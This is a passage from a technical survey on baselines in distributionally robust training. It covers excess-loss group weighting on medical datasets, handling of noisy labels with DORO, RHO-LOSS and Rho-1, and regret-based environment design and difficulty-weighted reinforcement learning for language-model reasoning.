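The bound also covers training on the raw loss, which is the same as setting every baseline to zero. The error for group $g$ is then $-L_g^*$, so the spread of the errors is the difference between the highest and lowest irreducible loss. Estimated baselines therefore have a better guarantee than no baselines only if the spread of their errors is smaller than this difference.

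### An invented bigram example

Suppose news has an entropy of 60 bits per sentence and reviews have 40. Words in news sentences often depend on much earlier words, which a bigram model cannot use, so its loss is 4 bits above the entropy on news but only 1 bit above on reviews. These figures are invented, and real bigram errors are probably much larger.

For topics that share no sentences and an unrestricted model, the earlier formula for calibrated DRO gives each topic a probability proportional to $2^{-e_z}$.

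| Baseline | Error in bits, news / reviews | Spread | Model probability, news / reviews | Largest excess loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact entropies | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bigram, equal errors | +4 / +4 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bigram, unequal errors | +4 / +1 | 3 | 0.11 / 0.89 | 3.17 |
| None (raw loss) | −60 / −40 | 20 | nearly 1 / 0.000001 | 20.00 |

When the baseline errors are unequal, a baseline that is too high for news makes the model's predictions of news look better than they are, so training gives news too little weight. The excess loss on news rises to 3.17 bits. This is 2.17 bits above the optimum, an increase within the bound of 3 bits. Training with this baseline still works far better than training without one.

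Sentence length can also make the errors unequal. If the bigram model's error is 1 bit per word in both topics, but news sentences have 25 words and review sentences have 12, the errors per sentence are 25 and 12 bits, a difference of 13 bits. Comparing losses per word would remove this difference.

### Cost and likely error of each kind of baseline

| Baseline | Extra training | Where the baseline tends to be too high |
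|---|---|---|
| Simple model | Very little | Groups with structure that the simple model cannot use |
| Separate model per group | One model per group | Groups with little data |
| Shared reference model | One model | Groups that the reference model neglects |
| Cross-validated estimate | Many fits per group | Groups with little data, unless a safety margin reverses this |

The simplest baseline ignores the input. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried this on hospital records in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*. They subtracted the entropy of the outcome in each group, which is the loss of a model that gives every patient the group's average risk. In their largest data set, with 212,140 patients, 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44 died in hospital and 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89, so the entropies are 0.05 and 0.25 bits.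 Each baseline is too high by the amount of information the records contain about the outcome, so the errors differ if the records are more informative for some groups than for others.

Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models, balanced sampling and five versions of group DRO, on five prediction tasks. The alternatives rarely did better than ordinary training. For deaths in hospital, with patients grouped by age, DRO made the predictions worse, especially for younger patients. The version with the entropy baseline did the least damage there, but it was still no improvement on ordinary training. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that real improvement may require more data or less noisy prediction tasks.

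A separate model for each group takes the input into account, but its accuracy depends on the group's size. For convex losses, Zhang and colleagues bound its expected error by a constant divided by $\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. The bound for a group with 100 examples is ten times that for a group with 10,000. The small group's baseline is therefore likely to be overestimated the most, so DRO gives too little weight to the group that most needs protection. Measuring the loss on the training data can instead make the baseline too low, because a model may memorise a small group, as it did with the smallest languages in translation.

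The simplest procedure Zhang and colleagues describe uses three equal sets of examples from each group: one to train the separate model, one to measure its loss, and one to train the shared model. A developer can skip the second set by running both models on the same examples and comparing their losses directly.

If there are too many groups for this, Zhang and colleagues suggest using one reference model for all of them, as in DoReMi. Its error on a group is its excess loss on that group. In the earlier six-sentence example, a reference model trained on 10% reviews has errors of 3.32 bits on reviews and 0.15 bits on news. DRO with these baselines reproduces the reference model, so the worst excess loss stays at 3.32 bits, compared with 1.58 bits without a baseline.

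Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the reference model with the lowest average loss across the groups, counting each group equally. In the example, this reference has an excess loss of 1 bit on both topics, so the errors cancel and DRO finds the optimum. With real data, a reference trained with equal weight on each group may overfit the smallest groups.

### Medical data with different tests

The fourth kind of baseline comes from Konti and colleagues, who studied patients with different sets of medical tests. A model given only questionnaire answers may have a high loss because they contain little information about the disease. Adding tests cannot raise the lowest achievable loss if the patients come from the same population, because a model doesn't have to use the extra results.

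They used three data sets:

- NHANES, a US health survey with 17,005 adults. The task is to predict cardiovascular disease, and the three groups completed different amounts of the assessment.
- Fed-Heart, with 920 patients from four hospitals that recorded different measurements. The task is to predict heart disease.
- EMBED, with 128,680 breast-imaging records. The task is to classify breast density, and the six groups have different combinations of X-ray views.

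They also designed a version of each data set in which the groups share no features. In NHANES, they chose the features so that the groups' reachable losses would differ more than those of the original groups.

To estimate a group's reachable loss in NHANES and Fed-Heart, they used nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the group's training patients into five parts and set one aside.
2. Use the other four parts to compare 14 candidate predictors, by training each on two-thirds of these patients and testing it on the remaining third, in rotation.
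3. Retrain the best candidate on all four parts and measure its loss on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the five parts and average the losses.

The candidates include a constant prediction, small networks for one group and a joint model for all groups. The procedure needs up to 215 fits per group, but all the models are small. Separating steps 2 and 3 matters because the best of 14 scores is partly luck, so it would tend to be too low as an estimate of the reachable loss. With nesting, the estimate is on average no lower than the best loss the candidates can reach. It is usually somewhat higher, because each candidate learns from a limited number of patients.

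Konti and colleagues then subtracted a safety margin, which they computed with the bootstrap. This method draws repeatedly from the measured losses, with replacement, and recalculates the average each time to show how much the average varies by chance. They used 4,000 draws and an error level of 5%. The margin makes it less likely that training treats removable loss as unavoidable.

The spread bound implies that an equal margin for every group would not change the solution. Only the differences between margins matter, and small groups tend to have large margins. The table shows the Fed-Heart version without common features. Losses in these medical experiments are in natural units.

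| Hospital | Patients | Estimated loss | Margin | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 303 | 0.624 | 0.054 | 0.570 |
| Hungarian | 294 | 0.457 | 0.107 | 0.349 |
| Switzerland | 123 | 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.027 |
| VA | 200 | 0.567 | 0.098 | 0.468 |

The figures are averages over five data splits. The Swiss baseline is slightly above the difference between the two preceding columns because the procedure replaces negative baselines with zero. The margin removed almost all of the Swiss estimate and widened the gap between the highest and lowest baselines from 0.39 to 0.54.

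### Results of the complete method

The complete method also changes the architecture. Each group has its own encoder, a network that turns its features into 64 numbers, and a shared network makes the prediction from these numbers. Learned reference points, called anchors, pull the encodings of patients with the same outcome together, regardless of group. The table compares the method with separate models, three methods for incomplete data and, where the groups share features, models that use only the shared features.

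| Setting | Worst excess loss, complete method | Worst excess loss, competitors |
|---|---|---|
| NHANES, original groups | 0.280 | 0.262–0.327 |
| NHANES, designed | 0.278 | 0.299–0.373 |
| Fed-Heart, original groups | 0.206 | 0.210–0.518 |
| Fed-Heart, no common features | 0.219 | 0.178–0.201 |
| EMBED, original groups | 0.240 | 0.390–2.982 |
| EMBED, no common features | 0.219 | 0.323–4.152 |

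The method did best in four of the six settings, including the designed version of NHANES. In the original NHANES groups, group DRO on the raw loss, using only the features that all groups share, had a lower worst-group loss (0.523) than the complete method (0.548). Konti and colleagues infer that the shared features already contain most of the information about the disease. The baselines of the three groups were also close, between 0.242 and 0.279, so there was little difference in difficulty to correct.

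The Fed-Heart result without common features depends heavily on the margin. The complete method's lowest loss at any hospital was 0.246. Subtracting the Swiss baseline of 0.027 gives exactly the reported worst excess of 0.219, so the hospital with the lowest loss counted as the worst served. Without the margin, the baseline would have been 0.237 and the excess only about 0.01. The competitors' scores also come from subtracting the Swiss baseline. The comparison still counts against the new method, because its loss on the Swiss patients was higher than the competitors' losses, which ranged from 0.205 to 0.228. The low baseline should have given these patients extra weight, but it did not lead to better predictions for them.

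The NHANES scores have another problem, because all the methods gave extra weight to the rarer outcome during training, while the baselines came from the unweighted loss. About 10.5% of the participants have the disease, so predicting a 10.5% risk for everyone gives an unweighted loss of only 0.34. The methods' worst-group losses were between 0.52 and 0.70. Much of the reported excess probably comes from this mismatch, which a better model could not remove. If the mismatch adds about the same amount for every group, it does little harm to the group weights, but it makes the size of the excess hard to interpret.

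### What excess loss contributes by itself

To separate the effect of the baseline from that of the anchors, Konti and colleagues trained the same architecture without anchors on the average loss, the raw worst-group loss and the worst-group excess loss. These are the worst excess losses in the original groups:

| Data | Average loss | Group DRO, raw loss | Group DRO, excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
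| NHANES | 0.328 | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| Fed-Heart | 0.230 | 0.197 | 0.276 |
| EMBED | 2.587 | 0.177 | 0.165 |

Subtracting the baseline improved the result by about 0.01 on NHANES and EMBED and worsened it by 0.08 on Fed-Heart. The two improvements may be due to chance, since Konti and colleagues report no significance tests for the ablation. They also chose the step size for each method by its worst raw loss on validation data, which is not what the excess-loss version optimises.

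The complete method improved results most on EMBED, but very little of that improvement came from the baseline. Switching from average-loss training to raw-loss group DRO removed more than 90% of the worst excess loss. Both versions of group DRO without anchors did better than the complete method, which scored 0.240. Without common features, raw-loss group DRO again had a lower worst-group loss on EMBED than the excess-loss version (1.004 versus 1.021).

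Even in the designed version of NHANES, excess loss did not help by itself. Without anchors, its worst excess was 0.295, compared with 0.284 for the best variant trained on raw loss. Adding anchors lowered it to 0.278, which gave the complete method its narrow lead.

Excess loss did better on synthetic data, where Konti and colleagues could calculate the true reachable losses. All the simulated patients came from the same population, but the groups differed in which tests were recorded. In one version, the largest group had 4,000 patients. Its tests were so noisy that its reachable loss was 1.01, compared with 1.10 for guessing among the three classes. The smallest group had 100 patients and very informative tests, with a reachable loss of 0.15.

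Raw-loss group DRO concentrated on the largest group, although it had almost nothing left to gain there. It ended 0.02 above the reachable loss on that group and 0.51 above it on the rarest. Training used estimated baselines, but the next table gives the worst excess over the true reachable loss, averaged over six runs.

| Tests and size of rarest group | Separate models | Average loss | Group DRO, raw loss | Group DRO, excess loss |
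|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test in common, 100 | 0.435 | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.387 |
| One test in common, 30 | 0.831 | 0.929 | 0.672 | 0.653 |
| No tests in common, 100 | 0.124 | 0.289 | 0.270 | 0.124 |
| No tests in common, 30 | 0.196 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.195 |

With no tests in common, the baseline more than halved the worst excess loss of group DRO, but this only brought the shared model level with separate models. In the second row the baseline made little difference. The largest group there had 20,000 patients and the rarest only 30, and the model did so badly on the rarest group that that group's raw loss also became the highest. DRO then selected the rarest group with or without the baseline.

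These synthetic data strongly favour a baseline. Konti and colleagues chose the noise so that the reachable losses would differ widely, by 0.86 in the version with a common test and 0.89 in the other. The estimated reachable losses in the two versions of NHANES differ by only 0.04 and 0.07.

### When an estimated baseline is worse than none

A baseline can make the result worse if the groups are about equally difficult and the estimates are noisy. In the original NHANES groups, the estimated reachable losses differ by about 0.04, so by the spread bound, leaving out the baseline can raise the worst excess loss by at most about that much. A baseline whose errors differ by 0.1 across groups would have a weaker guarantee than the raw loss. The bound gives only the largest possible harm, so such a baseline may still do better than the raw loss in a particular case.

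Before subtracting a baseline, a developer should therefore compare the differences between the estimates with their uncertainty. In the original Fed-Heart groups, the estimates for Cleveland, Hungarian and VA range from 0.466 to 0.567, a spread of 0.10, and their margins range from 0.084 to 0.146, so the data hardly show which of these hospitals is the hardest. Switzerland's estimate is much lower, at 0.238, but it has the fewest patients and a margin of 0.163. Excess loss also did clearly worse than raw loss in these groups.

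More data reduces random errors, but it does not correct a reference model that systematically fits a group poorly. The reference model trained on 10% reviews would give the same misleading baseline with any number of training sentences, because the mixture causes the error. To detect this, the developer can train a separate model on the group and test it on held-out data from that group. If its loss is well below the baseline, the baseline is too high and training would under-weight the group.

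## Noisy examples and unsolvable tasks

The previous sections mostly covered baselines for groups, such as topics, languages or hospitals, but raw losses also mislead an adversary that chooses among single examples. If somebody has labelled a photograph of a coat as a shirt, a good classifier will have a high loss on it, and lowering that loss means learning the mistake. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, an adversary that looks for hard tasks may propose impossible ones.

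### Wrong labels in the worst case

Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class data set are wrong at random, and the inputs otherwise identify the class perfectly. Average-loss training then gives the true class a probability of 90%. The loss is 0.15 bits on correctly labelled examples and 3.32 bits on wrongly labelled ones, so every wrongly labelled example has a higher loss than every correctly labelled one.

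At $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR over examples is the average loss on the wrong labels alone. A model can reduce it by giving those labels more probability, until it gives both classes 50% for every input and every loss is 1 bit. Its predictions then no longer depend on the input. The same happens at any $\alpha$ up to 0.2, but at $\alpha = 0.5$ the true class gets 80%. This is the same failure as at the sentence level, with wrong labels in place of ungrammatical sentences.

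*DORO* shows a similar effect on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. With 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-squared DRO had lower test accuracy than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch. The researchers then trained a model on the average loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, average-loss training did only slightly worse, but both DRO methods became much worse and unstable again.

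Many of the 1,000 removed examples may have been labeled correctly. No method in the study predicted reoffending correctly for more than about 70% of the test set, so many of the highest losses probably belonged to people whose records suggested the opposite outcome. No model could have predicted their labels from the data.

### Discarding the highest losses

DORO stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. It assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary distribution of outliers:

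$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\epsilon)\,P + \epsilon\,\tilde P .$$

At each step, DORO sorts the losses in a batch, discards the highest fraction $\epsilon$, and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. In a batch of 25 examples with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, CVaR with DORO discards the five highest losses and averages the next five.

The researchers tested it on COMPAS, CelebA (where the task was to recognise blond hair) and CivilComments (where the task was to classify online comments as toxic or not). The table gives accuracy on the worst group in per cent.

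| Data | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

DORO improved on CVaR each time, but the gain for chi-squared DRO on CelebA was only 0.6 points, and DORO had an extra setting to tune. The researchers did not use group labels in training, but they did use them to choose the best model on validation data.

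Discarding high-loss examples can also discard a real minority. The smallest CelebA group contains about 0.8% of the images. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, DORO discards more images than the group contains, and if the model does badly on that group, its images are among the first discarded. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest at $\epsilon = 0.005$ and fell at larger values. The researchers suspect that 0.005 is close to the true share of noise, but the drop could also mean that trimming had started to remove the minority.

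The theory behind DORO does not rule this out. It bounds the worst group's loss by the larger of two terms, one of which is

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma^2$ is a limit on the mean squared loss. With $\alpha = 0.008$ and $\epsilon = 0.005$, this is about $27\sigma$. But the limit on the squared loss already implies that no group of that size can have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or $11\sigma$, so the bound adds nothing for such a small group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and that its filter can fail even in the simple problem of estimating a mean.

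### A baseline for each example

DORO treats every very high loss as noise. To distinguish a wrong label from a hard but learnable example, one needs information besides the current loss. As with single sentences, subtracting the entropy does not help. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, use the loss of a reference model that has not trained on the example. Their method, RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection), ranks examples by

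$$L[y \mid x;\, \mathcal D_t] - L[y \mid x;\, \mathcal D_{\text{ho}}],$$

where $\mathcal D_t$ is the data the main model has trained on so far and $\mathcal D_{\text{ho}}$ is a separate holdout set. They train a small reference model on the holdout set and record its loss on every training example once. At each step they draw a large random batch and train on the tenth of it with the largest differences.

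| Invented example | Model's loss | Reference loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Selection by raw loss would pick the wrong label. RHO-LOSS picks the learnable example, since other data helps to predict its label.

The difference approximates how much training on an example would improve predictions on the holdout set. By Bayes' rule, this improvement equals how much training on the holdout set would improve the prediction of that example. The second quantity takes much less computation because one reference model serves for all examples.

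RHO-LOSS is a rule for selecting training data and not a form of DRO. It has no uncertainty set, and its aim is a low average loss on the holdout set. It is still a useful test of the baseline, because Mindermann and colleagues compared it with selection by the raw loss. These are the final accuracies in per cent:

| Data | Random selection | Highest loss | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
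| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomised | 85 | 28 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomised | 50 | 4 | 60 |
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 72 |

On clean CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, selection by raw loss worked almost as well as RHO-LOSS. When a tenth of the labels were randomised, the accuracy of raw-loss selection fell from 90% to 28%, while RHO-LOSS stayed at 91%. This comparison isolates the effect of the baseline better than most of the group experiments do.

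The main experiment used Clothing-1M, a dataset of over a million clothing photographs from the web, many of them mislabeled. Random selection took 30 epochs to reach 69% accuracy, and RHO-LOSS took two. Across five network architectures, RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer training steps and 2.7 times less computation, including the computation for the reference model.

The reference model was only 62% accurate. Mindermann and colleagues explain that even a weak model has a high loss on wrong labels, because the holdout set does not help predict them. But a reference model can also have a high loss on an example because it has seen too few like it. In a version of CIFAR-100 where a fifth of the classes supplied 80% of the data, RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer examples from the rare classes than random selection did, while selection by raw loss took more. Selecting fewer rare examples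 is sensible for average accuracy, but for worst-group accuracy it repeats the problem of a reference model that neglects a group. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour or neglect minorities, and suggest training the reference model on a holdout set in which all groups count equally.

### A baseline for each token

*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) applies the same subtraction to the tokens of a language model. Lin and colleagues first continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on individual tokens. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, fell notably for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. They attribute the persistently high losses to text that is inherently hard to predict.

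Rho-1 trained a reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of selected mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models. During the main training, the model processed the whole text, but only the 60% of tokens whose loss most exceeded the reference model's loss contributed to the update. DoReMi averages these excess losses over a domain to set that domain's weight, whereas Rho-1 uses them to accept or reject each token. Like RHO-LOSS, Rho-1 selects data without a worst-case objective.

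After 15 billion tokens of web text, a model trained on only some of the tokens averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine mathematics and science tests, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on all of them. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2% when trained on 70% of the tokens, compared with 55.8% when trained on all of them.

Much of this gain probably came from the selected text rather than from avoiding noise. A token has a large excess loss if the reference model predicts it well, and a reference model trained on good mathematics predicts mathematical tokens best. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the reference model on ordinary web pages and scored tokens by its loss or its uncertainty, accuracy on six of the tests rose by at most 3.3 points, compared with about 23 points for the main method. The two experiments differ in both the scoring rule and the reference data, so they do not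 fully separate the causes. *ssToken* (2025) still describes selection with a reference model as a substantial improvement over training on all tokens, but calls for more practical methods.

### Worst-group training with wrong labels

Wrong labels also affect DRO with known groups. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped a share of the training labels in Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs, and in CelebA. They then compared the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with that of their own method, POTER.

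| Data and method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

Subtracting a group baseline would probably not have helped group DRO. All images in a Waterbirds group have the same label, so a model trained on one group could reach a baseline loss of zero by always predicting that label, even where it is wrong. The training set has about 3,500 landbirds on land and only 56 waterbirds on land. If the groups are defined by the noisy labels, flipping a tenth of the labels would move about 350 landbirds into the group of waterbirds on land. Training on the worst group would then mostly teach the model wrong labels.

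POTER gives more weight to training images that resemble validation images of the same label from the rare groups, rather than setting weights by the loss. This requires a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. A landbird mislabeled "waterbird" looks unlike the real waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight.

Jo and colleagues also put all the noise into the minority groups. With a noise rate of 60% in those groups, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds. A competing method that corrects each label using similar images fell to 7.5%, presumably because most of those images also had wrong labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) likewise learns its weights from a carefully labelled set with known groups. It gave almost all mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. Unlike DORO, both methods therefore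 need a trustworthy sample of the minority groups.

### Environments that nobody can solve

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that increase its return, which is the total reward it collects. To train an agent that can handle many environments, such as every maze of a certain size, designers can have an adversary choose the training mazes. If the adversary's objective is to minimise the agent's return, its best strategy is to wall off the goal. The return is then zero whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing.

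In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) replace the return with Savage's regret, the gap between the best possible return in an environment and the agent's own. They illustrate this choice with two policies and two environments, and no policy gains anything in the second environment.

| Policy | Return in environment 1 / 2 | Lowest return | Regret in environment 1 / 2 | Largest regret |
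|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 0 | 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 / −1 | −1 | 0 / 1 | 1 |

Maximising the lowest return selects policy A, which never achieves anything, whereas minimising the largest regret selects policy B, whose return is 1 lower than A's in the hopeless environment but 100 higher in the other.

Nobody knows the best possible return in a newly generated maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with another agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains the agent of interest (the protagonist), an antagonist and an adversary that builds the environments. The estimated regret is

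$$U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}),$$

where $U$ is the return in the same environment. The protagonist learns to reduce this gap, while the antagonist and the adversary learn to increase it. Suppose the protagonist follows policy A and the antagonist has learned B for the first environment and A for the second. The gap is 100 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so the adversary picks the first, where the protagonist has something to learn. An adversary that minimises return would see a return of 0 in both and have no reason to prefer the first.

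On Labyrinth, a hand-designed maze not used in training, an agent trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials. An agent trained against a return-minimising adversary succeeded in 10%, and an agent trained on random obstacles never did. On Maze, another hand-designed maze not used in training, the three agents succeeded in 18%, 0% and 0% of trials, respectively. With a simulated hopping robot, a return-minimising adversary that could push on the joints at full strength drove the reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

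The antagonist has the same role as the reference model and can be wrong in the same way. If neither agent can yet solve a difficult maze, the gap is zero, as it is for an unsolvable maze. PAIRED therefore favours environments slightly beyond the protagonist's ability, but it may overlook harder ones until the antagonist learns to solve them.

### Regret that no agent can remove

Even exact regret can mislead the adversary. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent gets 1 for finding it and −1 for choosing the wrong side. The best it can do is guess, for an average return of 0. But each maze taken alone has a policy with a return of 1, so the regret in both stays at 1. The adversary can also choose ordinary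 mazes, but their reward, and therefore their regret, is at most 0.9. It therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the agent hardly practises the mazes it could still learn. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

In the earlier theory's terms, the baseline assumes a separate policy for each maze, while the agent must use one policy for both. The same mismatch can occur in supervised learning if even the best shared model has a high excess loss on one group. Training can then stay focused on that group even though others could still improve.

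A game with 64 levers shows how large the effect can be. One lever is correct and earns 1, and the others earn −1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, but this makes all rewards ten times as large. Guessing then returns about −9.7 on average, while the best possible return is 10, so the irreducible regret is about 19.7. If the correct lever is visible, the regret cannot exceed 2, even for an agent that always pulls a wrong one. An adversary guided by regret therefore almost always hid the correct lever, and the agent it trained failed even when that lever was visible.

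ReMiDi, the remedy proposed by Beukman and colleagues, trains in stages. It first minimises the largest regret as usual. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arose in the environments with the largest regret, removes any environments the agent can't distinguish from them, and minimises the largest regret over the rest. In the lever game, the agent still guessed when the answer was hidden but was always right when the answer was visible.

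They designed these experiments to have high irreducible regret, which they note had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well in every environment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still bases its training on regret, on the grounds that regret is highest when an environment is challenging yet solvable. In the T-mazes, however, an agent can solve each environment only if it can identify which one it is in.

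### Problems that a language model never solves

Developers now train language models to reason by giving them mathematics problems and rewarding correct answers. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward on that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one of four attempts is correct, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others' are about −0.6, so training makes the correct answer more likely. If all four are wrong, or all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

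*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to such problems. It groups problems by difficulty, measured by how often at least one of eight attempts has recently been correct, so a problem changes group as the model improves. On three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts was on average 10.6% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary GRPO.

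Their method applies the weights by scaling the advantages, which are all zero when every attempt at a problem fails. Any weight on problems that the model never solves is therefore wasted. The loss that guides the adversary is also an uncertain measure of difficulty. It combines the GRPO objective with a penalty for moving away from the original model. A problem's advantages average to zero, so the GRPO part is zero for every problem, easy or hard, until the model starts to differ from the version that produced the attempts. The improvement is therefore evidence that adaptive weights help, but little evidence that raw loss is a good guide to difficulty.

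Other researchers select problems by the variance of their rewards. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, this variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero at 0 or 1. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this argument to keep problems of intermediate difficulty. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prioritize problems with high variance and report higher final accuracy with as few as a third of the training steps. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) predicts the variability before the model attempts a problem, which avoids attempts that would teach the model nothing.

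Variance indicates whether a problem is useful now, but not whether the model could ever solve it. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it has a 92% chance of failing eight times in a row, and the problem then looks the same as one with a wrong answer key. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore trains in rounds, each using the hardest range of problems that still contains enough on which the model can earn a reward. The range changes as the model's abilities do. Regret is also still used. *Frontier Learning* (2026) compares its method with uniform sampling and the best competing selection rule on the DICE problem set. Neither exceeded about 35% accuracy at any learning rate tested, well below the paper's own method.

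As with high-entropy text, then, a poor score on a reasoning problem can mean either that the model has not yet learned something or that it cannot. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) likewise conclude, in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, that a measure of difficulty has to separate noise from other hard examples. A baseline has to make this separation in every setting, but the consequences of getting it wrong differ. Extra weight on impossible tasks, or on text that a model already predicts as well as possible, wastes updates, while extra weight on wrong labels teaches the model errors. The entropy of a topic stays fixed during training, but a problem that gives no reward now may become solvable after the model has learned easier ones, so its baseline has to change with the model.
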